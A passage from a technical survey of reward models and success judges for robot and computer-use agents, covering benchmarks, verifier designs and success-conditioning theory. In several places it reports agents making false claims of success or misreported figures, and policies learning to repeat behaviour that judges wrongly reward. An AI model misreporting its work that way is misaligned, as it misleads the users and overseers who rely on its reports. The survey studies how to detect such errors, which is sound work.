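
- Progress at each frame. In a demonstration of T frames, the target at frame t is simply t/T.
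- Success at each frame. In a demonstration, the target is 0 until the last frame and 1 there.
- A preference between two videos, according to which one better fulfils the instruction.

The training loss is the sum of one term for each:

L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ

A failed attempt has no known progress value, but it is clearly worse than a successful demonstration of the same task, so the preference term can use it. Liang and colleagues add two kinds of artificial comparison. In one, the two videos show different tasks and the instruction fits only one of them. In the other, part of a demonstration runs backwards, so the robot appears to undo its work, which is a rough substitute for episodes like the knocked-out mug. Every video in a comparison has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue.

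Robometer is therefore partly a process reward model. Its success output can also serve as an outcome reward, or as a signal to end an episode once the task is done.

The main test used recordings from three institutions that none of the models had been trained on. Liang and colleagues measured how well each model's final scores ordered failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at the same task. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a reversed one. Robometer scored 0.64, RoboReward 4B 0.50 and RoboReward 8B 0.47. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's data, so both the method and the additional data seem to have helped. An ablation supports this. A version that learned only progress scored 0.31, adding preferences raised it to 0.54, and adding the failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

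Robometer also did better as a reward on a real robot. In one reinforcement learning experiment, a policy that started at 20% success reached 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward 4B. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, even though its training set included many mismatched instructions. These errors ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake. The comparison doesn't isolate how well each model judges success, because Robometer also gave rewards during the episode.

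### One question about one frame

The judges so far all need large training sets. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, leave the vision-language model as it is and try to give it an easier question. Their method, VLMeg, is for policies that learn from scratch, whose early attempts mostly come nowhere near success. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the researchers fine-tune a video generator on three to five expert videos of the task.
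2. At the start of each episode, the generator takes the first camera image and produces a video of the task being completed from there. The later frames of this video become the success references.
3. During the attempt, a small image encoder E compares every observation oₜ with the reference frames vᵢ. The similarity score is sₜ = maxᵢ cos(E(oₜ), E(vᵢ)), which is at most 1.
4. If the score never reaches 0.95, the success reward is 0 and the large model is not consulted.
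5. Otherwise, VLMeg picks the frame with the highest score and sends it to GPT-5.5 together with the first frame, the last generated frame and a description of the task. GPT-5.5 answers 1 if the task is complete and 0 if it isn't, and that answer is the success reward for the episode.

Another option is to show the model the last frame, but by then the arm may be blocking the view or in a confusing position. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of arm position with unobstructed images of a robot turning a faucet. When the arm was close to its position in the expert video, GPT-5.5 classified every success and failure correctly. When the arm was elsewhere, the model recognised only 20% of the successes and rejected 80% of the failures, an average of 50%, which is no better than guessing. It seems to have relied on the arm even though the state of the faucet was visible.

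The reference images also raised accuracy, from 42% to 100%. The failures in this test were hard to detect because the arm was in the right place but had not touched the faucet.

These diagnostics all come from one faucet task, with 20 images in each set. (The figure of 42% can't come from 20 single answers, so it may be an average over repeated queries.) The diagnostics show that the arm's position can mislead a strong model, but not how often this happens in other tasks. When used as a reward, the method did better than several trained reward models on 12 simulated tasks, with the help of a second reward for following the generated video.

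Choosing the most similar frame also means using the any-moment definition of success. In the episode with the knocked-out mug, that frame would probably show the mug resting in the sink, and GPT-5.5 would get no information about what happened next. This matters less for tasks like closing a drawer, whose results are seldom undone. The gate can also withhold the success reward from an attempt that succeeded, because the similarity may stay below 0.95 if the robot completes the task in a position unlike the expert's.

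### A probability from ten frames

In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) takes the more conventional approach of giving an open 27-billion-parameter model ten frames spread evenly over the attempt, plus the last frame from any additional cameras, so the order of events is at least partly visible. When Chen gave the same model only final frames, it was much worse at separating successes from failures on unfamiliar robots.

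RoboJev doesn't write an explanation. It computes a score z₁ for the word "true" and z₀ for "false", and converts them into a probability of success:

p = exp((z₁ + b₁)/T) / [exp((z₀ + b₀)/T) + exp((z₁ + b₁)/T)]

Calibration sets the constants b₀, b₁ and T after training so that the probabilities match the observed success rates on validation data. If it works, about 80% of the attempts that get a probability of 0.8 succeed.

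RoboJev's training set has 52,598 episodes, 10,216 of them labeled by other models. For these labels, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both had to give the same answer with at least 90% confidence, and the episode was dropped if Claude Opus 5.5 had also labeled it and disagreed. Like RoboReward, RoboJev also learns from shortened videos and mismatched instructions. On some of the data, training penalizes answers that move too far from the original model's.

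The table shows balanced accuracy on two test sets. The first comes from the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm that also appears in the training data. The second comes from labs and robot set-ups that RoboJev's robot training did not include.

| Judge | Input | SO-101, 268 attempts | Unfamiliar set-ups, 459 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 frames, plus final views if available | 95.2% | 78.2% |
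| Same model before robot training | Same as RoboJev | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 frames | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 frames | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 frames | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| Robometer 4B | Full video | 67.7% | 59.8% |

Robot training improved RoboJev's results on the SO-101, the arm in its training data, but brought no measurable benefit elsewhere. Most of the gain was on tasks that were also in the training data. On 80 attempts at two tasks left out of training, RoboJev scored 92.5%, compared with 91.3% for the original model and 96.3% for both Astra and Sol. The GPT and Claude models were given fewer frames, so the table probably understates what they can do.

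Robometer's low scores are partly due to the choice of cutoff. On the unfamiliar set-ups, it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 82% of the time, so it ranked attempts better than it classified them as successes or failures at a cutoff of 0.5.

RoboJev has a milder version of the same problem. The average gap between its probabilities and the actual success rates was 3 percentage points on the SO-101 and 15 on the unfamiliar set-ups, where its probabilities were often too low. Chen recommends labelling some local attempts to choose a cutoff before using the model on a new robot.

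A third test used 200 public videos from the robotics community. The person labelling them excluded 65 because the outcome was too ambiguous, and RoboJev judged 93.3% of the remaining 135 correctly. Chen has not yet tested RoboJev as a reward for training a policy.

### Real failures from many robots

RoboReward was not tested on mostly real failures from many robots until *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, September 2026). The paper collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources and kept the original labels, after replacing wrong or ambiguous examples found in a check of about a quarter of them. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally. In the rest, someone staged the mistake or altered the data afterwards.

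Of the 13 judges tested, Gemini 3 Flash did best, with a balanced accuracy of 77%, followed by Gemma-4-31B with 75%. RoboReward 8B scored 62%, while the model it was fine-tuned from scored 67.5% with the same prompt and settings. All five models built to detect robot failures scored below their starting models, although for two of them the difference was less than half a point. RoboReward's training had clearly improved its scores on its own benchmark, so what it learned seems to have been too specific to that data.

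Some published accuracies are also weak evidence that a judge can tell success from failure. RoboFAC-7B, one of the specialised judges, had a reported accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures, so labelling every attempt a failure would have scored almost as well. In a balanced sample of 60 attempts from the same source, it labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

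Accuracy depended most on what a judge had to see. The models did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved, and badly when it depended on contact. On precise assembly tasks, such as fitting parts onto a board, the best model reached 60% accuracy and the average was 52%. Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of Gemma's reasoning on attempts it had misjudged. The reasoning often described something as unclear and then assumed success. In one case, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma's output described the apple as visible in the bowl. Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones, so letting it reason for longer may not help.

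Giving the judge a closer view raised balanced accuracy slightly, from 77.3% to 79.7%. One copy of Gemini 3 Flash marked the part of the image most relevant to whether the task was done, and another judged the video cropped to that part. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, and balanced accuracy on the assembly tasks reached only 59%. A camera may not show whether a part is fully seated. Four of the sources also recorded forces or sound, which might reveal contact more directly, but the judges received only images and the instruction.

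## Outcome reward models for agents that use computers

A computer-use agent operates software as a person does, through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Its record is in some ways easier to judge than a robot's video, because a screenshot can show the price, date and name on a booking as text. But the record can be very long, and some results never appear on the screen.

A judge can receive the user's instruction, the agent's actions, the screenshots, the agent's written reasoning and its final answer. The actions show what the agent tried, such as clicking "Save", but not whether it worked. The reasoning and the answer are only the agent's claims. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that looked up an image-captioning model and reported a 6.2% improvement on a standard quality score, although the abstract of the model's paper, which the agent had open, gave 2.8%. A judge that reads only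 the answer cannot notice this error.

In a long attempt, the decisive evidence may be in one screenshot out of a hundred. In *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), people recorded themselves doing desktop tasks, and the median task took 121 steps. One task was to make a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows the person drawing a pentagon. The person then recoloured and exported the logo as requested, so a judge would notice the error only by comparing the logo's shape with the instruction.

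Sending the judge the whole trajectory is not always practical. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), where a judge labels every step, a single request could contain hundreds of screenshots and take up 500 MB, and the researchers succeeded only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Sending only the last few screenshots can leave out a mistake the agent made earlier. Much of the work in designing a judge is therefore choosing which evidence to send.

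### Three ways to select the evidence

WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web are benchmarks of tasks on live websites. Each has its own judge, and Online-Mind2Web's is called WebJudge. Rosset and colleagues compared these two judges with their own, the Universal Verifier.

| | WebVoyager judge | WebJudge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5.2 |
| Screenshots | All, or the last 30 if there are too many | Those most relevant to the task | Those most relevant to each criterion |
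| Actions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Final answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rubric for the task | No | No | Yes |

The WebVoyager judge reads the screenshots and the answer together and returns a verdict. WebJudge first lists the key points of the task, then rates each screenshot for relevance and judges from the highest-rated ones. It leaves out the final answer because agents sometimes invent things. This protects it from false claims of success but makes an error in the answer, like the 6.2%, hard to catch.

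### How the Universal Verifier works

One of the test tasks was to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The Universal Verifier judges such an attempt in seven steps:

1. It writes a rubric from the instruction alone. The criteria here are to identify the face wash, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase up to the point of payment.
2. It scores each criterion from the agent's actions and claims, without the screenshots.
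3. It rates every screenshot against every criterion and keeps the few best for each. One screenshot scored 10 for identifying the face wash and 0 for the other two criteria, while the last one scored 10 for the purchase.
4. It notes what each selected screenshot shows, decides which conditional criteria apply, and corrects any assumptions in the rubric that turned out to be false.
5. It rescores the rubric with this evidence, and the screenshots overrule the agent's claims. The agent lost a point here for copying the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron".
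6. It searches the attempt for side effects, such as extra items in the cart, because a rubric written in advance can't list everything that might go wrong.
7. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The verifier can repeat the last three steps several times and take a majority vote on the outcome. Even without voting, checking a typical attempt with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls, most of them in parallel.

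The rubric is written before scoring because, in an early version, a single call did both and the model chose criteria that suited whatever the agent had done. Early rubrics also contained requirements that no user had stated. When the task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify, the rubric also required ticket details and links. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed, but it passed with 5 out of 6 under the improved rubric. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics produced about half of the gain in Cohen's kappa during development.

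Comparing the scores made with and without screenshots helps the verifier catch claims that the agent made up. A model that has the screenshots may use them to fill in support for an unfounded claim, which scoring without them helps to expose.

An outcome reward model needs a separate rule for missing evidence. If an agent reports that a business has no online booking, and none of the pages shows a booking option, the claim passes. But an agent fails if it names the best hockey team in a conference after checking only one of the two divisions, because it didn't look at everything it needed to.

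### False positives and false negatives

Rosset and colleagues tested the judges on two sets of web-agent runs. In-house annotators labelled 140 runs, and external annotators labelled the 106 runs on live websites described earlier. The table gives each judge's false positive rate (FP), the share of successes it rejected (FN), and kappa.

| Judge | Model | Internal FP | Internal FN | Internal κ | External FP | External FN | External κ |
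|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier accepted very few failed trajectories, but it rejected about a third of the successful ones. On both sets, it rejected more successful trajectories than the original WebVoyager judge did.

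Both sets favour the Universal Verifier somewhat. Its main designer tuned it over 32 experiments and measured agreement on the internal set each time. The published rates also imply that this set has only about 59 failures, so the result is compatible with an underlying false positive rate of 5%. Annotators gave the external labels in the table after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict. Measured against their earlier, independent labels, it passed 5% of failures but rejected 62% of successes. Rosset and colleagues don't report how the other two judges compare with those independent labels, so it is unclear how much of the Universal Verifier's advantage on the external set would remain.

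The choice of judge can change a benchmark result by a factor of two. Fara-7B, a small agent, completed 74.6% of WebVoyager's tasks according to the WebVoyager judge, but 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. The true figure may lie in between, since the WebVoyager judge passes many failures and the Universal Verifier rejects many successes.

### A better model or a better procedure

Running the older judges on GPT-5.2 made them stricter. The WebVoyager judge's false positive rate on the internal set fell from 45% to 10%, but its false negative rate rose from 24% to 44%. WebJudge's kappa on that set fell. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design, not from a stronger model.

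In another experiment, they ran the Universal Verifier with weaker models on the internal set, and the results were more mixed. With GPT-4o, it passed 36% of failures and rejected 12% of successes, both lower than the WebVoyager judge's rates with the same model. With o4-mini, the rates were 15% and 25%, again lower than WebJudge's. The procedure therefore helps, but it brought false positives close to zero only with a strong model. In the same experiment, the Universal Verifier reached a higher kappa with GPT-5 than with GPT-5.2 (0.72 versus 0.68), and with GPT-5 it passed about 5% of failures.

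Rosset and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could design the verifier by itself. They deleted the verifier's roughly 2,000 lines of prompts, kept the code, and gave Claude Opus 4.6 the general design principles. The agent could revise the prompts repeatedly to raise kappa, but the system undid any change that increased false positives. Kappa levelled off near 0.55 after about a day, whereas the human designer had reached about 0.7 in three weeks.

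The agent mostly fixed individual errors by adjusting thresholds or wording. The human had used the same kind of errors to draw general rules, such as separating minor quibbles from critical failures, and these rules produced the largest gains.

When the agent started from the human's best version instead, it improved that version. Its most useful change was to pass the rubric score to the final step. If the score was 95% or higher, the verifier had to name a specific critical problem before it could return "failure". However, kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 across repeated runs of the same prompts, so part of the improvement could be luck.

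### Errors in reading the record

In a broader comparison, Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges, using models from 2025 or earlier, on *AgentRewardBench*, the collection of 1,302 expert-labelled web-agent runs. None reached 70% precision. The best was a GPT-4o judge that read the agent's reasoning and actions and a text description of the final page. It had 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. If the test runs succeeded as often as the whole collection (27%), this judge wrongly passed only about 13% of failed runs, and its precision was low mainly because failures were so common.

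Judges often accepted the agent's account. One task asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. Extra information did not always help. A GPT-4o mini judge had a precision of 64.5% with the final screenshot alone and 62.1% when the text description was added. Its precision in detecting side effects was about 7%.

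*CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) covers desktop software, such as spreadsheets and image editors, instead of websites. It contains 272 runs by seven agents, all under 25 steps, of which 139 were successful. Of the seven open models tested as judges, GLM-4.5V did best, with 82.9% precision and 80.1% accuracy using the stricter of two prompts.

As with robots, specialised training did not reliably help. One model was trained to judge on 860 runs, all in the Chrome browser. On the wider range of software, it recognised only 20% of successes and was less accurate than the model it started from.

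The team also combined three judges, made from two models and two prompts, and accepted a verdict only when all three agreed. This raised precision to 89.8%, and 93.3% of the "failure" verdicts were correct. The published rates imply that about a third of the runs got no verdict. The team has not tested what happens if an agent trains without those runs, which may include the most informative ones.

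An analysis of 53 of GLM-4.5V's mistakes suggests that the screenshots usually contained the evidence it needed. The model reasoned badly from correct observations in 19 cases and misread the screen in 16. The evidence was missing from the screenshots in only one case, where the task was to compress an image to under 600 KB and the file size never appeared.

### Errors on long attempts

In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on text records of agents that call software tools. Their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, has 1,171 pairs of records, which cover complex planning, recovery from errors, unsafe requests, and situations where the available tools don't help. For each pair, the judge has to choose the better of two attempts at the same task, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the judge can tell if a task was done.

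The best judge, Qwen-Plus, chose correctly 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5 scored 84.8% on unsafe requests but only 45.8% on the hardest planning tasks. Accuracy held up on inputs under about 4,000 tokens, but beyond 32,000, several judges did worse than chance. Judges often preferred an agent that completed the original plan even though the user had changed the request midway, and they tended to prefer agents that used a tool when none was needed.

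*AgentHorizon* tests pass-or-fail verdicts on long attempts. People recorded themselves following both instructions in each pair of similar ones. Matching each recording with the other instruction then produced failures that look competent. This resembles the way RoboReward changes instructions, except that people wrote both instructions and reviewers checked the results. Lù and colleagues then separated out 528 hard cases that three open models had often misjudged.

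On these cases, GPT-5.5 had a balanced accuracy of 68.6% when it received the whole record at once. It reached 80.9%, the best result of any judge, when it could search the record with software tools and choose which screenshots to open. The open model Qwen 3.6 27B did worse with the tools, falling from 77.6% to 70.4%. Searching seems to help only if the model can identify what to look for. On the easier cases, both models scored above 92% with tools.

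People made the recordings, so they contain no false claims by an agent. They test whether a judge detects a mismatch with the instruction, but not whether it would accept an agent's false claim of success.

### Judges that act in the environment

All the judges described so far read a record of what the agent did. In February 2026, Cui and colleagues introduced VAGEN, a judge that can also use the computer after the agent has finished. Checking a result is often easier than producing it. An agent buying a book has to search, order and pay, but a judge only has to open the list of orders to check the purchase.

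Before VAGEN starts, a language model condenses the agent's log to what it observed and did, leaving out its plans. VAGEN then works in up to three stages:

1. It reads the summary and the last screenshot, and gives a verdict if they are clear enough.
2. If they aren't, it opens earlier screenshots of its choice.
3. If it is still unsure, it investigates the computer in the state the agent left it. It can run commands and Python code, or use the mouse and keyboard.

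Cui and colleagues compared VAGEN with other judges on desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model for every judge. The table shows each judge's accuracy against the human-corrected labels for runs by a strong agent and a weak one.

| Evidence available to the judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs | UI-TARS-1.5-7B runs |
|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| Last screenshot and all actions | 79.8% | 82.2% |
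| Last 15 screenshots | 83.7% | 86.7% |
| Last 15 screenshots, all actions and the agent's text | 84.7% | 85.3% |
| Record and live computer (VAGEN) | 92.9% | 93.4% |

Adding the weak agent's own text slightly reduced accuracy, perhaps because it contained more false statements.

In further tests scored against the benchmark's scripts, VAGEN's accuracy was 83.1% with all its tools and 78.5% when it could only read the record. Removing commands and code lowered it to 82.0%, while removing the mouse and keyboard lowered it to 79.4%. VAGEN's advantage therefore seems to come less from access to hidden files than from being able to open the right window and look again. That would fit the finding in *CUARewardBench* that judges mostly err by misreading or misinterpreting evidence already on the screen.

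Programs that read the state of an application can also do better than a judge that sees only the record. In *OpenComputer* (2026), hand-coded checks matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks. A language model with the same checklist, which could retrieve any screenshot, matched them on 95. The checks could directly read information that the model had to infer from part of a terminal window. But someone has to write such checks for each task, and they can be wrong in the ways described earlier.

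In *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the judge chooses its checks as it goes, but follows set rules for what counts as evidence. It inspects the computer before writing its rubric, so it knows, for example, where an application stores its notes. The judge can use the agent's claim to have finished to decide where to look, but not to establish that a requirement was met. To mark a requirement as unmet, it needs evidence from at least two separate checks. The judge abstains if no mandatory requirement has failed but at least one remains unsettled.

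On Android phone tasks, VeriCUA marked 7.7% of failed runs as successes, compared with 15.4% for a judge that used the same model to read the record of the run. On OSWorld, the rates were 13.9% and 27.9%. VeriCUA gave a verdict on about four fifths of the runs, and those verdicts were correct 95.1% of the time on Android and 88.7% on OSWorld. The OSWorld labels came from test scripts, so some of VeriCUA's apparent false positives may be successes that the scripts rejected.

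A judge that acts on the computer needs it exactly as the agent left it, and restoring that state for every check is slow. The judge can also destroy evidence by changing a setting or overwriting a file. When Cui and colleagues ran VAGEN several times on the same machine to take a majority vote, they told it to make only read-only checks and had a second model screen its actions. Removing these restrictions lowered accuracy only slightly, since most checks only involved reading. They still recommend running such judges in an isolated environment with limited permissions, because a mistaken click in a real account could be impossible to undo.

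## Filtering trajectories by success

The simplest way to train on a judge's verdicts is to imitate the attempts that passed and discard the rest. The procedure is a loop:

1. The current policy attempts a set of tasks, and the system records every trajectory.
2. The judge marks each trajectory as a success or a failure.
3. The system keeps the successes.
4. The policy trains to predict the actions in those trajectories.
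5. The new policy makes fresh attempts, and the loop starts again.

Researchers who train language models call this rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning, and roboticists often call it filtered behaviour cloning. A general name is success conditioning. The loss in step 4 is the usual one for imitation, restricted to successful attempts:

ℓ(π) = E[ −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) | success ]

The learner doesn't need a value function or have to work out which action mattered. The method also suits robots, because many of the best robot policies generate actions by a process that gives no simple formula for an action's probability. Ordinary policy gradients require that formula, but these policies can still learn by imitation.

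Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, ran the loop on a real robot arm with five tasks, including stacking blocks, scooping peanuts into a bowl and drawing a circle on a whiteboard. The starting policy had trained on 25 demonstrations of each task and succeeded 46% of the time. In each round the robot made 50 attempts per task, the researchers marked the successes, and the policy trained on them. The success rate rose to 64.8% after one round and 75.2% after two. A reinforcement learning method with the same number of attempts reached 50%, although the researchers tested it only ten times per task.

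### What passes the filter

With a model as the judge, some failures pass too. Let p be the policy's success rate, FP the judge's false positive rate and FN the share of successes that it rejects. Out of N attempts, the judge keeps N·p·(1 − FN) successes and N·(1 − p)·FP failures, so

precision = p(1 − FN) / [p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP]

The table applies this to two judges of web agents, with the error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured on their internal test set.

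| Judge | FP | FN | Successes in 1,000 attempts | Successes kept | Failures kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 100 | 68 | 9 | 88% |
| WebVoyager judge | 45% | 24% | 100 | 76 | 405 | 16% |
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 500 | 340 | 5 | 99% |
| WebVoyager judge | 45% | 24% | 500 | 380 | 225 | 63% |

The WebVoyager judge keeps more of the successes than the Universal Verifier does, but at a 10% success rate it also keeps about five failures for every success. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the number of successes per failure. Filtering multiplies the odds by (1 − FN)/FP, which is 68 for the Universal Verifier and 1.7 for the WebVoyager judge. A judge with a multiplier of 1 would do no better than keeping attempts at random.

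When successes are rare, false positives matter far more than false negatives. Suppose the policy succeeds 10% of the time. If the Universal Verifier rejected half as many successes, its precision would rise only from 88% to 90%. If its false positive rate were 5%, which the small test set can't rule out, precision would fall to 60%. With its error rates on the external test set (8% and 31%), precision would be 49%. Collecting more attempts can replace the successes that a strict judge rejects, but it leaves precision unchanged. (False positives also limit what a judge can gain by picking the best of many attempts.)

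The formula treats the error rates as fixed, but they depend on how the policy fails. As a policy improves, its failures may become harder to detect, such as leaving the mug on the rim of the sink rather than never touching it. If the Universal Verifier's false positive rate rose from 1% to 10% while the policy's success rate rose from 10% to 50%, precision would end at 87%, slightly below where it began. Training on false positives also makes them more common, because the policy learns to repeat the behavior that the judge wrongly accepted. Measured error rates therefore go out of date during training, and someone has to label new attempts to update them.

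A poor filter can cancel the benefit of training. In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared two judges for training an agent to use unfamiliar desktop software. An off-the-shelf model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had a precision of 26% to 32% on office and professional software, depending on how many screenshots it received. A small model fine-tuned for judging had a precision of 69%. The agent began with a 13.0% success rate on tasks in VS Code, a code editor. Training it to imitate the trajectories approved by the first judge lowered this to 10.1%, while using those approved by the second raised it to 23.2%. These percentages fit 23 tasks run three times each, so the decline would amount to only two runs, and the difference between the judges, which would be nine runs, is more convincing.

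### A stricter cutoff

Guo and colleagues got a second source of training data from a video model, which they trained to predict what the robot's cameras would show after each action. They ran the policy inside the video model to generate 500 simulated attempts per kind of task in each round. A fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL 4B judged each attempt from 16 frames.

The judge was too lenient when it only answered yes or no. On 40 trajectories that Guo and colleagues had labelled themselves, it passed 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures. Its false positive rate was 44%, and its precision was 65% in a sample where 55% of the trajectories had succeeded. They instead kept a trajectory only if the model assigned the word "yes" a probability above 0.8, and they report that this substantially reduced false positives.

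A higher cutoff cannot recover the 7 successes that the judge missed, and it also discards any of the other 15 with a probability of 0.8 or less. This matters little when a computer can generate more attempts, but it would matter more if a robot had to make each one. The lost successes are also unlikely to be a random sample. They probably include unusual ways of doing the task, attempts with a poor camera view and tasks that are hard to judge, so the policy may get the fewest examples where it needs them most.

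In this set-up, the video model can show a success that the real world would not have produced, and no cutoff can catch that error. Guo and colleagues checked for it by taking 50 clips in which the robot touched something and replaying the recorded actions inside the video model. A version trained on expert demonstrations showed success in 11 of the 20 interactions that had really failed. After further training on the policy's own attempts, including the failures, it did so in 1 of the 20. The failed attempts were useful for training the video model, even though the policy never imitated them.

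With the imagined successes added to the real ones, the policy succeeded in 74.4% of trials after one round and 86.8% after two, compared with 64.8% and 75.2% with real successes alone. Each figure comes from 250 trials, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The result supports the pipeline as a whole but doesn't show how much the stricter cutoff contributed.

### What imitating successes optimizes

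*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, January 2026) proves that success conditioning solves a precise optimization problem, although it looks like a heuristic because nothing in the procedure explicitly maximizes the success rate.

Let π₀ be the policy that made the attempts, and let π₊ be the policy that imitates its successes perfectly. The probability that π₊ gives to an action is the probability that π₀ took that action in state s, given that the attempt later succeeded:

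π₊(a | s) = P(π₀ takes a in s | success)

Let Q(s, a) be the chance of success if the old policy takes action a in state s and then continues as usual, and let V(s) be the average of Q(s, a) over the old policy's actions. Bayes' rule gives

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

An action that succeeds twice as often as average therefore becomes twice as likely. How much this helps depends on how much the choice of action matters. Russo measures that by the action-influence, which is the squared ratio of the standard deviation of Q to its mean:

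I(s) = Σₐ π₀(a | s) · (Q(s, a)/V(s) − 1)²

If every action has the same chance of success, or if the policy always takes the same action, I(s) is zero.

Russo's main identity is that three quantities are equal in every state:

- the relative improvement, which is the average advantage of the new policy's actions divided by V(s)
- the size of the policy change, measured by the χ² divergence, Σₐ π₀ (π₊/π₀ − 1)²
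- the action-influence I(s)

The proof uses the fact that π₊/π₀ equals Q/V. Substituting this ratio into the χ² divergence gives I(s). The relative improvement is (Σₐ π₊Q − V)/V. The same substitution turns this into Σₐ π₀Q²/V² − 1, which is again the variance of Q divided by V².

In Russo's example, a policy chooses between two slot-machine arms that pay off with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The old policy pulls each arm half the time, so it succeeds 50% of the time. Among the successes, 49.5% come from the first arm and 50.5% from the second, and the new policy pulls the arms in those proportions. This gives it a success rate of 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. The relative improvement is 0.00005/0.5 = 0.0001, and the action-influence is (0.005/0.5)², which is also 0.0001. Always pulling the better arm would give 0.505, so one round of filtering closes only 1% of the gap, even with unlimited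 data and perfect labels.

The method does much better when actions have clearly different results. Suppose a robot has two ways of grasping the mug, which work 90% and 10% of the time, and it uses each equally often. After one round it uses the good grasp 90% of the time, and its success rate rises from 50% to 82%. This is a relative improvement of 64%, which equals the action-influence, (0.4/0.5)².

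The optimization problem that π₊ solves is a trust-region problem. A trust-region method looks for the largest improvement it can find without moving too far from the old policy, because data from the old policy says less and less about policies that behave differently. Russo proves that π₊ maximizes the estimated improvement subject to

Σₛ d₊(s) χ²(π ‖ π₀) ≤ Σₛ d₊(s) I(s)

where d₊(s) is the average number of visits to state s in a successful attempt. Engineers who use other trust-region methods, such as TRPO, choose the limit themselves. In success conditioning the data sets it, and the limit is small when actions have little influence on success.

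The χ² divergence also lets the new policy drop an old action with little penalty, but prevents it from suddenly favouring an action that the old policy rarely took. Because Q is at most 1, a single round multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/V(s). For example, a policy that succeeds half the time from state s can at most double the probability of any action there.

Exact success conditioning therefore never lowers the success rate. In every state, the new rate is at least (1 + I(s)) times the old one. When the method fails, it leaves the policy almost unchanged. Russo suggests using this as a diagnostic. An engineer can compare the old and new policies on the successful trajectories, without running new attempts, and a tiny change means a tiny improvement.

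"Exact" is a demanding condition, since it requires unlimited attempts, correct labels and a perfect fit. Russo bounds the effect of an imperfect fit. If the trained policy's loss exceeds the best possible loss by Δ, its success rate differs from that of π₊ by at most

√(M·Δ/2)

where M is 1 when the environment is deterministic and can be larger when it isn't. The loss adds up over all steps of an attempt, so Δ does too. With M = 1, an excess loss of 0.02 for a whole trajectory could change the success rate by as much as 10 percentage points. This is a worst case, but it is two thousand times the gain in the slot-machine example. Fitting errors can also make the policy change look larger than the improvement, and how well the diagnostic works in large training runs remains an open question.

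### Lucky successes

In a random environment, a bad action sometimes works. A robot that throws the mug at the sink occasionally lands it there, and the filter keeps that throw. Suppose throwing works 20% of the time and placing works 80% of the time, and the robot does each equally often. Throws then make up 20% of the successes. After training on the successes, the robot still throws the mug 20% of the time, but its success rate has risen from 50% to 68%.

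With enough attempts, luck slows the improvement but doesn't reverse it, because reliable placements outnumber lucky throws. But in a small batch, a lucky throw could be the only success to imitate.

Luck also affects which situations appear in the training data. If the counter is sometimes wet and the mug slides, most successes will come from dry counters. The trained policy will meet wet counters as often as before, but will have seen few examples of how to handle them. In Russo's words, imitating the actions "cannot re-create the luck". The factor M in the bound accounts for this by comparing how often the successful attempts visited each state with how often π₊ will visit it. For a language model that only writes text, M is 1, because each new word leads to a known next state. M is not guaranteed to be 1 in a kitchen or on a live website, where the same action can lead to different states.

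### When "success" is a proxy

Filtering attempts with graded scores requires a rule for what counts as a success. Russo describes a method that preserves the original goal. For scores between 0 and 1, it labels an attempt with score Y a success with probability Y. An attempt with a score of 0.7 then passes 70% of the time, and filtering improves the average score.

In practice, engineers more often set a threshold and keep every attempt above it. This is a proxy for the real objective. Russo proves that, in any state, the gain from filtering on a proxy relative to the gain from filtering on the true objective is

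√(I_proxy / I_true) × correlation

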